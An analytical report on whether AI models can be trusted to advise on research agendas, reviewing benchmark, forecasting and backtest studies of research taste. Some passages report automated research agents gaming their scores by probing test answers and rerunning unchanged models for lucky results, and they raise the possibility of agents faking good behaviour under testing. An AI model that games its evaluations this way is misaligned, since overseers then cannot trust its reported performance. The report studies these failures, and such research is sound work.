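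Models have done better on other tests. For *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 proposals from nine AI systems. The experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.56, and the three best AI judges correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59. *IdeaScientist* concludes that AI judges are a reasonable proxy for experts. The comparison slightly favors the AI judges, because an average of two scores is less noisy than a single score. A third expert who agreed with the first two as closely as they agreed with each other should correlate with their average at about 0.63. The proposals may also have been easier to tell apart, since they came from nine systems of varying quality.

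Low agreement among humans also occurs outside safety research. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), agreement between people choosing among research proposals had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.238, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

### What agreement implies about accuracy

Suppose that one proposal in every pair really is better, that two judges each pick it with probability q, and that they make their errors independently. They agree if both are right or both are wrong:

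P(agree) = q² + (1 − q)²

Solving this for q gives q = (1 + √(2 × P(agree) − 1)) / 2. Agreement of 53% then corresponds to judges who are right about 62% of the time, 68% corresponds to 80%, and 77% corresponds to about 87%.

Researchers who agree barely more often than chance could still have useful judgment, because two fairly noisy judges will often disagree. But the 62% figure is very uncertain. With about 330 comparisons, 53% agreement is compatible both with pure guessing and with judges who are right 70% of the time.

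Much of the rise from 62% to 87% comes from keeping only pairs on which a confident researcher saw a large difference, so it doesn't mean that the researchers became that much better at judging. A group choosing which of two serious candidates to fund will often face the other kind of pair, on which the researchers barely agreed at all.

The formula also has a second solution, because two judges who are each right only 13% of the time agree exactly as often as two who are each right 87% of the time. Nobody thinks safety researchers are that inaccurate, but the agreement data alone can't rule it out.

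A more realistic worry is that the judges share a bias. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the formula becomes:

P(agree) = q² + (1 − q)² + 2ρq(1 − q)

Judges who are right only 62% of the time will agree 77% of the time if the correlation between their errors (ρ) is about 0.51, and judges who do no better than a coin flip will agree as often if ρ is 0.54. Their errors could be correlated if, for example, they all overrated proposals that used a fashionable technique. The ten researchers in TASTE came through two organisations in the same field, so they had probably read much of the same work and absorbed some of the same opinions.

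*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) examines a similar problem in AI systems that check claims. If two such systems have error rates of 10% and 5%, they will make the same mistake 0.5% of the time when their errors are independent, but up to 5% of the time when they aren't. The usual statistical bounds on shared error require knowing the right answers, which nobody knows for research proposals, but the paper derives a lower bound that doesn't require them. Such a bound could show that judges share some errors, but a low value wouldn't rule out many more.

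### Matching what researchers go on to publish

Researchers also reveal their preferences through the work they choose to do. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) uses these choices instead of expert ratings. The study collected the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI research, none of which was alignment. Agents built on six language models used this literature to write more than 90,000 proposals, and the study compared them with the papers that the same research communities published between January and August 2026.

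The team compared the proposals with the papers in two ways. First, they measured how much the two groups cited the same earlier work. Second, a language model summarised each document's type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and another model judged which of these matched. Rarer matches counted for more. Human papers don't match each other perfectly, so the team used the match among the 2026 papers as the human level. On average, the AI proposals reached about 26% of that level for citations and 18% for ideas.

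The agents came up with the problems and motivations in human papers far more often than the approaches or research plans. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals barely helped. Zhong and colleagues conclude that finding a problem is easier for the agents, and that their main weakness is working out a concrete approach to it. If that also holds for alignment, it is mildly encouraging for using AI advice on research directions. But an agent could share a research community's sense of which problems are worth studying without knowing which of them deserve more money.

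Researchers choose directions partly on merit, but also based on fashion, available data and their existing skills. A test of agreement with them would therefore penalise an adviser for correctly recommending a neglected direction. The team recognised this problem and had eleven reviewers rate 96 AI proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. The AI proposals scored lower on every measure of quality, and those with no human counterpart fell furthest behind on expected success. The team takes this as a sign that the unmatched proposals were mostly weak rather than overlooked opportunities.

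That seems plausible, but the evidence has two problems. The reviewers guessed that 86% of the AI proposals and 39% of the human papers came from an AI, so they weren't really blind to the source. And their ratings are themselves expert opinion, so they can't show whether experts are overlooking something.

Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100, while the other five models received between 36 and 47. Zhong and colleagues say that quality can't be inferred from how high or low the match is.

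*Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* describes a smaller test that does cover alignment. Models read only the main finding of each of four safety papers and proposed up to 64 further experiments per paper. Together, they recovered all eight hidden claims of one paper but only two of the seven in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did at least as well as the more capable Fable 5 on all four papers. The author concedes that a model could propose a good set of experiments that the researchers happened not to run.

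### When researchers carry out the rated ideas

If experts could reliably recognise good research in advance, it wouldn't matter much that agreement with them is only a proxy. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether they can. In an earlier study, experts in language processing had rated ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet above ideas from human researchers. Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one of these ideas to carry out; 24 of the ideas came from the AI and 19 from humans. Each researcher spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper on the results. A further 58 experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

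| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas lost their lead and ended up slightly behind, although with only 43 projects the final difference wasn't statistically significant.

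Reviewers of the original ideas had often assumed that the experiments would work. Once they could see results, they also noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods, high computing costs and other weaknesses that they had almost entirely overlooked. Some AI ideas had benefited from ambitious plans, such as recruiting native speakers of many languages to judge a model's answers, but the researchers later replaced these plans with cheaper ones. Excluding the six ideas changed in this way didn't alter the main result.

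Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now far behind the best models, so the study is weak evidence about the quality of current AI ideas, but it is still informative about human reviewers. Expert ratings of the ideas barely predicted expert ratings of the finished research, with a correlation between overall scores of −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. The samples are small enough that the true correlations could be moderate, and all the ideas were about prompting language models, where good and bad proposals may be unusually hard to tell apart. Still, this is some of the most direct evidence available that a proposal's rating may be a poor guide to the finished work.

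In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals in a real selection round for the Fellows Program. The selectors didn't know that an AI had written them, and nobody noticed. One proposal ranked 37th out of 74 and the other came last. Baig and colleagues think that, with some human selection, models can now write proposals that researchers find comparable to human ones in a review of up to 30 minutes. They attribute this partly to the models' ability and partly to the limits of a quick review.

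### What a perfect score would mean

If the researchers' answers in TASTE are right 87% of the time, as the simple formula suggests, a model that always recognised the better proposal would match only 87% of them. A model that matched every answer would score higher, even though it would be right only 87% of the time. Any model that scored above 87% would have to be reproducing some of the researchers' mistakes.

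One *TASTE* author expects that AI companies will, roughly, try different training methods and keep those that score well on the benchmark. At current scores, this would probably improve a model's judgment, because models still have a lot of sensible expert opinion to learn. Later, it would teach the model the experts' shared errors while the score kept rising.

A model with a perfect score would be a good substitute for the researchers who supplied the answers, at least for short projects like these. That would be useful because Anthropic's staff already have more ideas than the company can pursue, and a model could screen thousands of proposals that no researcher has time to read. But it would be reproducing opinions that the researchers formed in about ten minutes, and nobody has tested whether agreement on four-month projects carries over to research directions that take years.

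The test counts every departure from expert opinion as an error, so even a perfect score couldn't show that a model makes better choices than experts do. A low score is also ambiguous, since a model might disagree with experts because its judgment is better. That is unlikely to explain today's scores, because much of the models' disagreement looks more like noise. Some models changed their stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points on average when the team swapped the order of the two proposals.

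The informative cases are those where a capable model and the experts consistently disagree. Finding out which is right requires doing the research, which is already feasible for small experiments. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), a separate agent attempted every experiment that a group of models proposed, including those the models had ranked last.

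## What a record of past research decisions can show

People often decide whose judgment to trust by looking at how earlier decisions turned out. A research group could judge an AI adviser the same way. If the adviser's recommendations did well where results have come in, the group would follow its advice where results are still years away.

For this inference to hold, the record has to include the failures and contain enough decisions to make luck an unlikely explanation for the good results. The group also has to assume that an adviser who is good at decisions with quick results is good at decisions with slow ones, because almost all the decisions in the record will have had quick results.

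### How many decisions rule out luck

Suppose that each decision is a choice between two research directions and that one of them later proves better. An adviser with no skill would be right half the time. The group wants a test that a coin toss would pass only 5% of the time and a skilled adviser would pass 80% of the time. If the skilled adviser is right with probability p, the group needs about this many independent decisions:

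n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

| How often the adviser is right | Decisions needed | Years at four agenda decisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 154 |
| 60% | 153 | 38 |
| 70% | 37 | 9 |
| 80% | 15 | 4 |

Halving the adviser's edge over a coin toss roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed. Even nine years is far too long when developers replace their models every few months, and the group would still have to wait for the results of the latest decisions. Four decisions a year is also optimistic when each is as large as dropping a research direction.

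Beating a coin toss is also a low standard. The group will want to know whether the adviser is better than its own research leaders. If the leaders are right 60% of the time and the adviser is right 70% of the time, showing that the adviser is better takes about 142 decisions, even if the group knows the leaders' success rate exactly. Stated probabilities carry more information than right-or-wrong calls, so using them could somewhat reduce the number of decisions needed.

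All of these figures assume that the decisions are independent, and research decisions often aren't. An adviser that favoured monitoring models through their written reasoning would have looked good repeatedly while models wrote most of their reasoning down, and then worse repeatedly as they stopped. Much of that record would be one bet counted many times. If every pair of outcomes has correlation ρ, then n decisions are worth only this many independent ones:

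effective n = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If decisions have a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, 100 of them count as only about 9 independent decisions. Adding more barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, or 10. At that correlation, an adviser who is right 70% of the time could never reach the 37 independent decisions it needs.

It is pessimistic to assume the same correlation between every pair of decisions. Outcomes are probably strongly related within a research direction but may have little in common across unrelated directions. If 100 decisions fall into 20 directions of five each, with a correlation of 0.5 within a direction and none between directions, they count as about 33 independent decisions. That is more useful, but 20 unrelated directions is more than most groups will ever pursue.

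### Failures that never enter the record

A record can also mislead because somebody chose what to put in it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen when developers test automated research by sending AI-written papers to conferences. Generating a paper is cheap, so a developer can submit many, announce the acceptances and never mention the rest. Reviewing is also inconsistent. The machine learning conference NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers, and the results suggested that a second review would reject roughly half of the papers accepted by the first. If a weak paper has a one in ten chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

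Choosing among advisers creates the same problem. If 20 advisers with no skill each take the test described above, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. A company that tries many models and prompts and then presents the record of the best one should expect that adviser to do worse later.

Even a complete list of results favours advisers who recommend little. Suppose 30 of 100 possible directions would succeed. A cautious adviser endorses 10, of which 7 succeed, and a bolder adviser endorses 40, of which 26 succeed. If the group only learns the results of endorsed directions, the cautious adviser has the better record, 70% against 65%, even though it turned down 23 good directions and the bolder adviser turned down 4.

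Wen and colleagues point out that human researchers typically publish only their final successes, whereas automated researchers record every negative result and dead end by default. A group could therefore get a much fuller record from an AI adviser than from a human one, provided the group keeps the logs itself and decides in advance which decisions count.

The group would still have to work out what each result implies about the decision behind it. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) notes that a research run can fail because of a bad choice or bad execution, and that the final result alone doesn't show which. A failed direction may have been worth trying anyway. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes an audit of agents' results that separated several outcomes the score didn't distinguish, including failures that usefully ruled out a direction. An adviser scored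 only on successes would learn to avoid recommending such experiments.

### Records of fast decisions

A record of slow decisions would take too long to build, so researchers have tested AI systems on fast ones. Anthropic tested them on single next steps, using 129 moments from real Claude Code sessions between January and March 2026. At each moment, the researcher had pursued something that sent the session off course for a while. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and suggested what to do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the researcher's idea or the tested model's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

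With 129 moments, each figure is uncertain by 8 or 9 percentage points either way. Anthropic also chose moments where the researcher had gone wrong, which gave almost any different suggestion an advantage. To check whether the judge was biased, the company repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of those cases.

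That is reassuring about the judge, which evidently doesn't just prefer whatever a Claude model proposes, but less reassuring about the advice. Suppose a model wins 64% of the time when researchers are going wrong and 20% of the time in all other moments. It would then beat them overall only if they were going wrong in more than about 68% of moments. A researcher doesn't know mid-session whether her current plan is a detour, so she can't consult the model only when it would help. The judge also had evidence of where the researcher's choice had led, but no such evidence for the model's suggestion.

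*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests models by running the experiments they propose. The benchmark has eight research tasks, in areas such as selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. The model describes an experiment in words, a fixed coding agent carries it out on one GPU, and the model reads the report and chooses the next experiment. A run ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours of elapsed time. The score depends on what the chosen experiments achieve, whereas TASTE compared models with expert opinion.

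Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same coding agent and the same budgets. A model's "compute multiplier" is the computing time the best human attempt at a task needed to reach a score, divided by the time the model needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 at roughly a thirtieth of the experts' cost per run. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, ignoring computing time, has doubled about every 15 months.

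This is the best evidence so far that AI systems can choose experiments as well as human experts. But the 95% interval around the 2.3 is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, for the reason the formula for correlated decisions describes. Opus 5.5 attempted seven of the tasks six times each (it refused the eighth), and each attempt involved many choices. Multipliers often differed between tasks by orders of magnitude, so most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks were in the benchmark, and in that respect the record is closer to seven cases than to 42 separate attempts.

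The tasks also suit AI systems unusually well. Jaffe and Sherburn designed them to be easy to verify, and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes. They fixed the research problem in advance, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether a model can tell which problems are worth solving. When they withheld the metric for four of the tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop isn't statistically significant, and the experts had been able to see the metric, so 0.54 understates how the model would do against experts who couldn't. But a group choosing between research directions has no such metric to give a model.

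Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. This weakness matters more when choosing research directions than in the benchmark's tasks, because the evidence on a direction is much noisier and a misreading takes longer to correct.

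The two Anthropic studies of automated alignment researchers are closer to the work an adviser on alignment would have to judge. In the weak-to-strong study, the agents recovered 97% of the performance gap, compared with 23% for the researchers, but there was no measurable gain on a production model. According to Anthropic, on new datasets the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, while their second-best recovered 75% on mathematics and worsened performance on coding.

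People also directed more of the research in that study than a reader might guess from the headline figures. Besides choosing the problem and the metric, they gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. When Wen and colleagues left these directions out, the agents soon converged on a few ideas, such as having a model train on its own outputs. The agents then made much less progress, though they still did almost three times as well as the human researchers. A main purpose of a research agenda is to spread effort across different directions, and the agents in this study did that well only when people had assigned the directions.

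The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. One was to change the answer to a single test question and see whether the overall score went up, which revealed the correct answer. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. They caught them and disqualified the results, but an adviser with influence over how people score its record could raise its own score in ways that are harder to notice.

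Chen and colleagues found better transfer in their August 2026 follow-up on ten kinds of misbehaviour. The methods they selected for further testing held up on unseen benchmarks and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the problems, 28 experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

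The comparison with people is uneven, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a fair contest. The human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test and revise it. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good and differed only by random noise, the top score would typically be about 2.6 standard errors too high. Some agents deliberately exploited this noise. The team confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, and in 26 of those the agent had rerun an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance.

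In the same study, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. The agent could only create training data, and an automated audit covering all ten problems scored the results. In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 solutions and reached a score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The result is impressive, and the task was much closer to real alignment work than the small-model experiments were, but it still shows skill at fixing problems that people had already identified and knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that agents have no score to improve when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

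### Knowing when to stop

An adviser on research agendas has to recognise when a line of work has failed, and the evidence on this is less favourable. Kirgis and colleagues tested this with what they call shadow evaluations. They took the central questions of two finished but unpublished papers, gave each question to an agent that couldn't see the paper, and asked the original authors to review the agent's work. One paper was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables has shifted away from what a model expects. For each question, a Claude Opus 4.8 agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to AI models, and separate GPU credits.

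The agents handled the engineering without much trouble, but the authors scored their papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Much of what went wrong involved the agents' decisions about when to stop. Both abandoned their most ambitious targets within ten hours, based on small experiments with hand-picked or synthetic data. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, with 110 hours left before its deadline.

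After that, the agents stuck with their chosen approaches for too long. A reviewing agent assessed their drafts about fifteen times and never recommended acceptance. In response, they narrowed their claims and added caveats, but neither went back to try a fundamentally different approach. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

So the agents gave up on ideas too easily but were too slow to abandon projects. An adviser with the same habits would probably drop promising directions after one disappointing pilot and then defend whatever remained. The original authors noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas, which suggests that at least some of those hypotheses deserved a longer trial.

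The study is limited to two papers, and its reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. The reviewers had also already answered the same questions in their own way. The agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had failed, which may have encouraged them to make negative results look better than they were. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. When they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the same failures appeared, although this agent spent its money too quickly instead of too slowly. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, and better models have come out since.

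Other work suggests that the problem is real but can be partly fixed. The agents in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* also tended to settle on the first explanation that looked defensible and write it up after one shallow pass. An outer program that kept them from finishing early made them search further, and in one case the agent still concluded that the original method was best. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, and it began listing in advance which results would make it abandon an experiment. Its compute multiplier rose by about 38%, though the uncertainty is large enough that the true effect could be zero.

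### Whether skill carries over to slow decisions

If AI systems keep improving at this rate, they will soon have long and excellent records on fast decisions. A group that wants advice on its agenda will then have to judge how much it can learn from those records. Bowkis and colleagues describe the problem in terms of training. The "true task" is what developers want an agent to do, such as designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. A "training proxy" is a related task that is easier to train on, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests. Developers hope that an agent trained on the proxy will do well at the true task, but they can't measure this directly because they can't evaluate the true task, which is why they use a proxy.

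The same difficulty arises when a group uses the proxy as a test. Suppose an adviser is two standard deviations better than average at choosing experiments. Its expected skill at choosing directions is 1.8 standard deviations above average if the two skills have a correlation of 0.9 across advisers, but only 0.6 if the correlation is 0.3. Nobody knows the correlation, because estimating it would require many advisers with long records of slow decisions.

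Skill at choosing the next step in a project seems likely to transfer in part to choosing which problem to work on, since both depend on knowing the literature, spotting flaws in evidence and estimating how hard something will be. Anthropic argues that day-to-day research is largely a chain of next-step decisions, so a model that makes them well should eventually be able to run its own investigation. That is plausible when the investigation's goal is settled, but a researcher can choose sensible next steps for years and still be working on the wrong problem.

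There is also some evidence that agents succeed on fast tasks partly because they get a steady supply of results. During development, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance for the agents to work through. The agents performed much worse than when they came up with ideas as they went along. Many ideas that sounded principled didn't work, and the agents wasted computing time on them that they would otherwise have redirected after early bad signs. Wen and colleagues hadn't validated this finding at full scale, but it fits with the drop that Jaffe and Sherburn saw when they withheld the metric. Choosing an agenda is much more like writing the pool of ideas in advance, because the group has to commit people to a direction before there are any results to correct it.

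Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward, neither of which is ready yet. Researchers could develop a good enough theory of how training generalises to predict performance on the true task. Or they could get better at evaluating the true task, perhaps by breaking it into parts that people can judge, and use those evaluations to check the proxy.

Some researchers who favour handing alignment work over to AI systems propose moving gradually from shorter tasks to longer ones. People would first test agents on tasks that take a person about three months. Those agents would help to build and test agents for six-month tasks, which would do the same for twelve-month tasks, and so on. Nobody would have to trust an agent on work very different from what it had already done well. Supporters also argue that the agents need only be at least as capable as the researchers they replace and behave in use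 as they did in testing. They see little reason for an agent's behaviour to change suddenly when the real task begins, unless it is deliberately faking good behaviour.

The last step works better for honesty than for skill. One critic gives the example of a kind, well-behaved musician who takes charge of an economy and ruins it. The musician's kindness was real, but nobody had tested their ability to run an economy. Likewise, an adviser that gives honest, excellent advice about experiments could give poor advice about research directions while still being honest.

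Critics also worry that small errors would build up from one step to the next. Supporters compare the process to a ball that rolls back to the centre of a bowl after a small push, because the agents at each stage could notice and repair such errors. Whether they would is an open question, and for research agendas it depends on whether anything reveals the errors. If the group waited for the outcome at each stage, moving from three-month decisions to four-year ones would take 3 + 6 + 12 + 24 + 48 = 93 months, or nearly eight years. If it didn't wait, each generation of agents would vouch for the next based on judgments nobody had checked.

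Faster research could shorten the wait for results considerably. If agents can do in six months what would take people five years, a decision that is now slow to show results might show them in six months. This should help most with directions that consist of many short experiments on existing models. It would help less with experiments that need a long training run, and not at all with questions about how a system that nobody has built yet will behave. Chen and colleagues similarly note that harder alignment failures may appear only during agentic work that lasts for days, so progress on them could be slower than progress on capabilities.

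### Testing advisers on finished research

Researchers could also use old decisions to add ones whose results take a long time to appear to the record. A language model's training data ends at some date, and the model shouldn't know what happened afterwards. In a backtest, researchers show the model what people knew at that date, ask it what to pursue, and compare its answer with what has happened since. Bowkis and colleagues recommend this because finished research contains hard-to-supervise tasks whose answers are now known. They suggest giving agents the documents, meeting notes and code from a finished project and checking whether the agents continue it as well as the original researchers did.

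Researchers have already run tests much like this. The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues used papers that existed but weren't public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Zhong and colleagues took the same approach when they compared AI proposals with the papers published in 2026, but they measured only agreement with researchers.

Backtests work best over short periods. If a model's training data ends in January 2026, by December there are only eleven months of later research to test it on. Testing advice about a direction that takes five years requires a model whose data ended five years ago, which would be far weaker than any model a group would now consult. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models with earlier cutoffs because more finished research is available to test them on. This makes sense for studying how training methods generalise, but an old model's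 score is weak evidence of how good a current model's advice is.

Hindsight can also bias the questions. People who write a backtest know which research directions turned out to matter, so they tend to ask about those and describe them in terms that became standard later. A model could then score well by picking the option described in the most detail. Researchers can reduce this risk by using proposals and planning documents written at the time, including those for projects that failed, but groups seldom keep discarded plans as carefully as successful ones.

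Alignment research is a young field, so even perfect records would cover few directions that have run long enough to judge. Many of those depended on the same few developments, such as the rise of large language models, so their outcomes are correlated. A backtest of the field's whole history might include dozens of decisions but provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent ones.

Testing a model on past research decisions is a better way to identify bad advisers than good ones. In an afternoon, a research group can find out whether the model repeatedly gives high ratings to directions that stalled for reasons people could have seen at the time. If it does, the group has good grounds for ignoring its advice. A model that does well may have good judgment, or it may have absorbed the views of the researchers whose directions happened to succeed.

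The largest gap in a backtest is that it has outcomes only for directions that somebody pursued. Suppose researchers had 20 candidate directions and worked on 5 of them. An adviser also recommends 5, and 2 are the same. The backtest can score those 2, but it can't show what would have come of the other 3. The less an adviser's recommendations overlap with what researchers pursued, the fewer of them can be scored, and an adviser that recommended only neglected directions couldn't be scored at all. For small experiments, researchers can fill the gap by running the rejected options too, as Kanke did in *rTaste*. This is much harder for a five-year research direction, because the people who might have pursued it have already spent those years on something else.

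## What calibrated forecasts of research success can show

Along with a recommendation, an adviser can give a research group the probability that each direction will succeed, and people can score those probabilities once results arrive. If the adviser is well calibrated, the group can take a stated 30% at face value. But even a perfectly calibrated adviser may be no help in choosing between directions.

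### Calibration and resolution

The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating what she believes. If she believes that the chance of success is p but states r, her expected score is:

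p × (1 − r)² + (1 − p) × r² = (r − p)² + p × (1 − p)

Her answer has no effect on p × (1 − p), and (r − p)² is zero only if she is honest.

Over many forecasts, the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

To calculate these, one groups the forecasts by stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its success rate. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's success rate and the overall success rate, so it measures how well the forecasts separate successes from failures. Base-rate uncertainty is the overall success rate multiplied by the overall failure rate, which is the same for everyone who forecasts the same events.

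Suppose a group has ten possible directions, two of which will succeed. The base-rate uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Three people make forecasts.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 20% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Tom | 50% for four, including both successes, and 0% for the other six | 0 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Iris | 60% for the two successes and 40% for the other eight | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

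Ruth and Tom are both perfectly calibrated, but only Tom helps anyone choose, because he rules out six directions that will fail. Ruth only reported the average success rate. An adviser that gave every alignment direction the field's usual success rate would also be perfectly calibrated.

Iris is badly calibrated and has the same Brier score as Ruth, yet a group that funded the two directions she rated highest would fund both successes. With enough past forecasts, the group could also correct her numbers by reading her 60% as nearly certain and her 40% as nearly hopeless. No such correction would make Ruth's forecasts useful. So resolution matters more than calibration when choosing between directions. Calibration becomes important when the group weighs a probability against a cost, or compares forecasts from different advisers.

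### Predicting which of two ideas works better

The simplest test of resolution is to ask which of two ideas will work better. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods from conference papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to predict which method did better on most of a set of benchmarks. They fine-tuned it on 6,000 earlier pairs, gave it a tool for searching older papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea had come out after its training data ended.

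The fine-tuned system picked the winner 77% of the time. GPT-4.1 without the extra training picked it about 52% of the time, and other leading models of the time did little better. The test counted a model as wrong if it changed its answer when the two ideas swapped places, so a model that guessed at random each time would have scored about 25%. So the models without the extra training may have had some skill that their inconsistent answers hid.

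The team also recruited 25 researchers in language processing to judge 45 of the harder pairs. Five of them judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority view was right on 22 pairs (49%), and the system was right on 29 (64%). With only 45 pairs, the size of the system's lead is very uncertain.

Besides predicting poorly, the experts agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would produce. On average, an expert sided with the majority of the five 75% of the time, while five people tossing coins would each side with their own majority about 69% of the time. The experts also shared errors. For example, mathematically complex ideas that turned out not to work often misled them.

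Published papers leave out many ideas that failed, so Wen, Si and colleagues also tested their system on unpublished ideas. Researchers had already carried out these ideas for Si and colleagues' study of human and AI proposals. The system predicted whether each idea would beat its baseline, and it was right in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%). Guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Always predicting that the baseline would win might also have scored well, but the paper doesn't report that score.

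On the Brier scale, a forecaster who is right 77% of the time and states 77% confidence in every pick scores about 0.18. One who is right 63.6% of the time, with 63.6% confidence in each pick, scores 0.23, which is close to the 0.25 of someone who always says 50%.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained much smaller models on a similar task. They took 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards in language processing, using most for training and 869 for testing. A model with 8 billion parameters got 77.1% right after training, while GPT-5 got 61.1% without this training. The same rule about swapped ideas applied, so guessing would have scored about 25%.

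The 77.1% doesn't really measure forecasting, because Mule and colleagues drew the training and test sets from the same leaderboards and years, though they kept the ideas in the two sets separate. The model could learn which kinds of methods had been winning in 2021, for example, and apply that to other methods from 2021. A research group never has this advantage when it chooses what to do next. On a harder test of 705 pairs from other fields and from papers published in 2024 or later, the best trained models scored between 46% and 49%, about the same as GPT-5. That is well above guessing but far below 77.1%.

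Some of the models also learned to explain their predictions. The version that did best on the newer pairs gave poor explanations, often writing that an idea was better because it was "more recent", even though the descriptions contained no dates. On the pairs from Wen, Si and colleagues, it was again the most accurate of the versions Mule and colleagues had trained, at 67.5%. A group that judged such an adviser by its reasoning would probably reject the version that forecast best, and would learn little about why its forecasts were right.

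### Forecasting one's own experiments

In both studies, people had already chosen the ideas. An adviser would also have to judge its own proposals, and Kanke tested this in *rTaste*. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, once working alone and once as a team of copies. For each experiment, the model named a statistic and a threshold, gave a probability that the result would pass it, and ranked the experiment against the other four. A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments and got results for 412.

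The models' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, about 20% better than the 0.240 they would have scored by giving every experiment the pass rate seen on the other papers. Tom's forecasts in the invented example were about 38% better than the base rate.

Kanke also asked a fresh copy of each model to make the same forecasts after reading only the paper and the descriptions of the experiments. The copies did about as well. The models that had designed the experiments had a Brier score that was better by 0.006, with a 95% interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse. Reading the code and searching the literature had therefore given the designers no measurable advantage. One reason may be that each description had to be complete enough for another agent to run the experiment, so the designers knew little that the copies did not.

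The forecasts also show that raw Brier scores can mislead when forecasters predict different events. The next table compares each model with a forecaster who knew the pass rate of that model's experiments and predicted it every time.

| Model | Share of its experiments that passed | Brier score from always stating that share | Model's Brier score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.160 | 0.120 | 0.040 |
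| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.210 | 0.169 | 0.041 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.236 | 0.189 | 0.047 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.250 | 0.199 | 0.051 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.248 | 0.222 | 0.026 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.206 | 0.251 | −0.045 |

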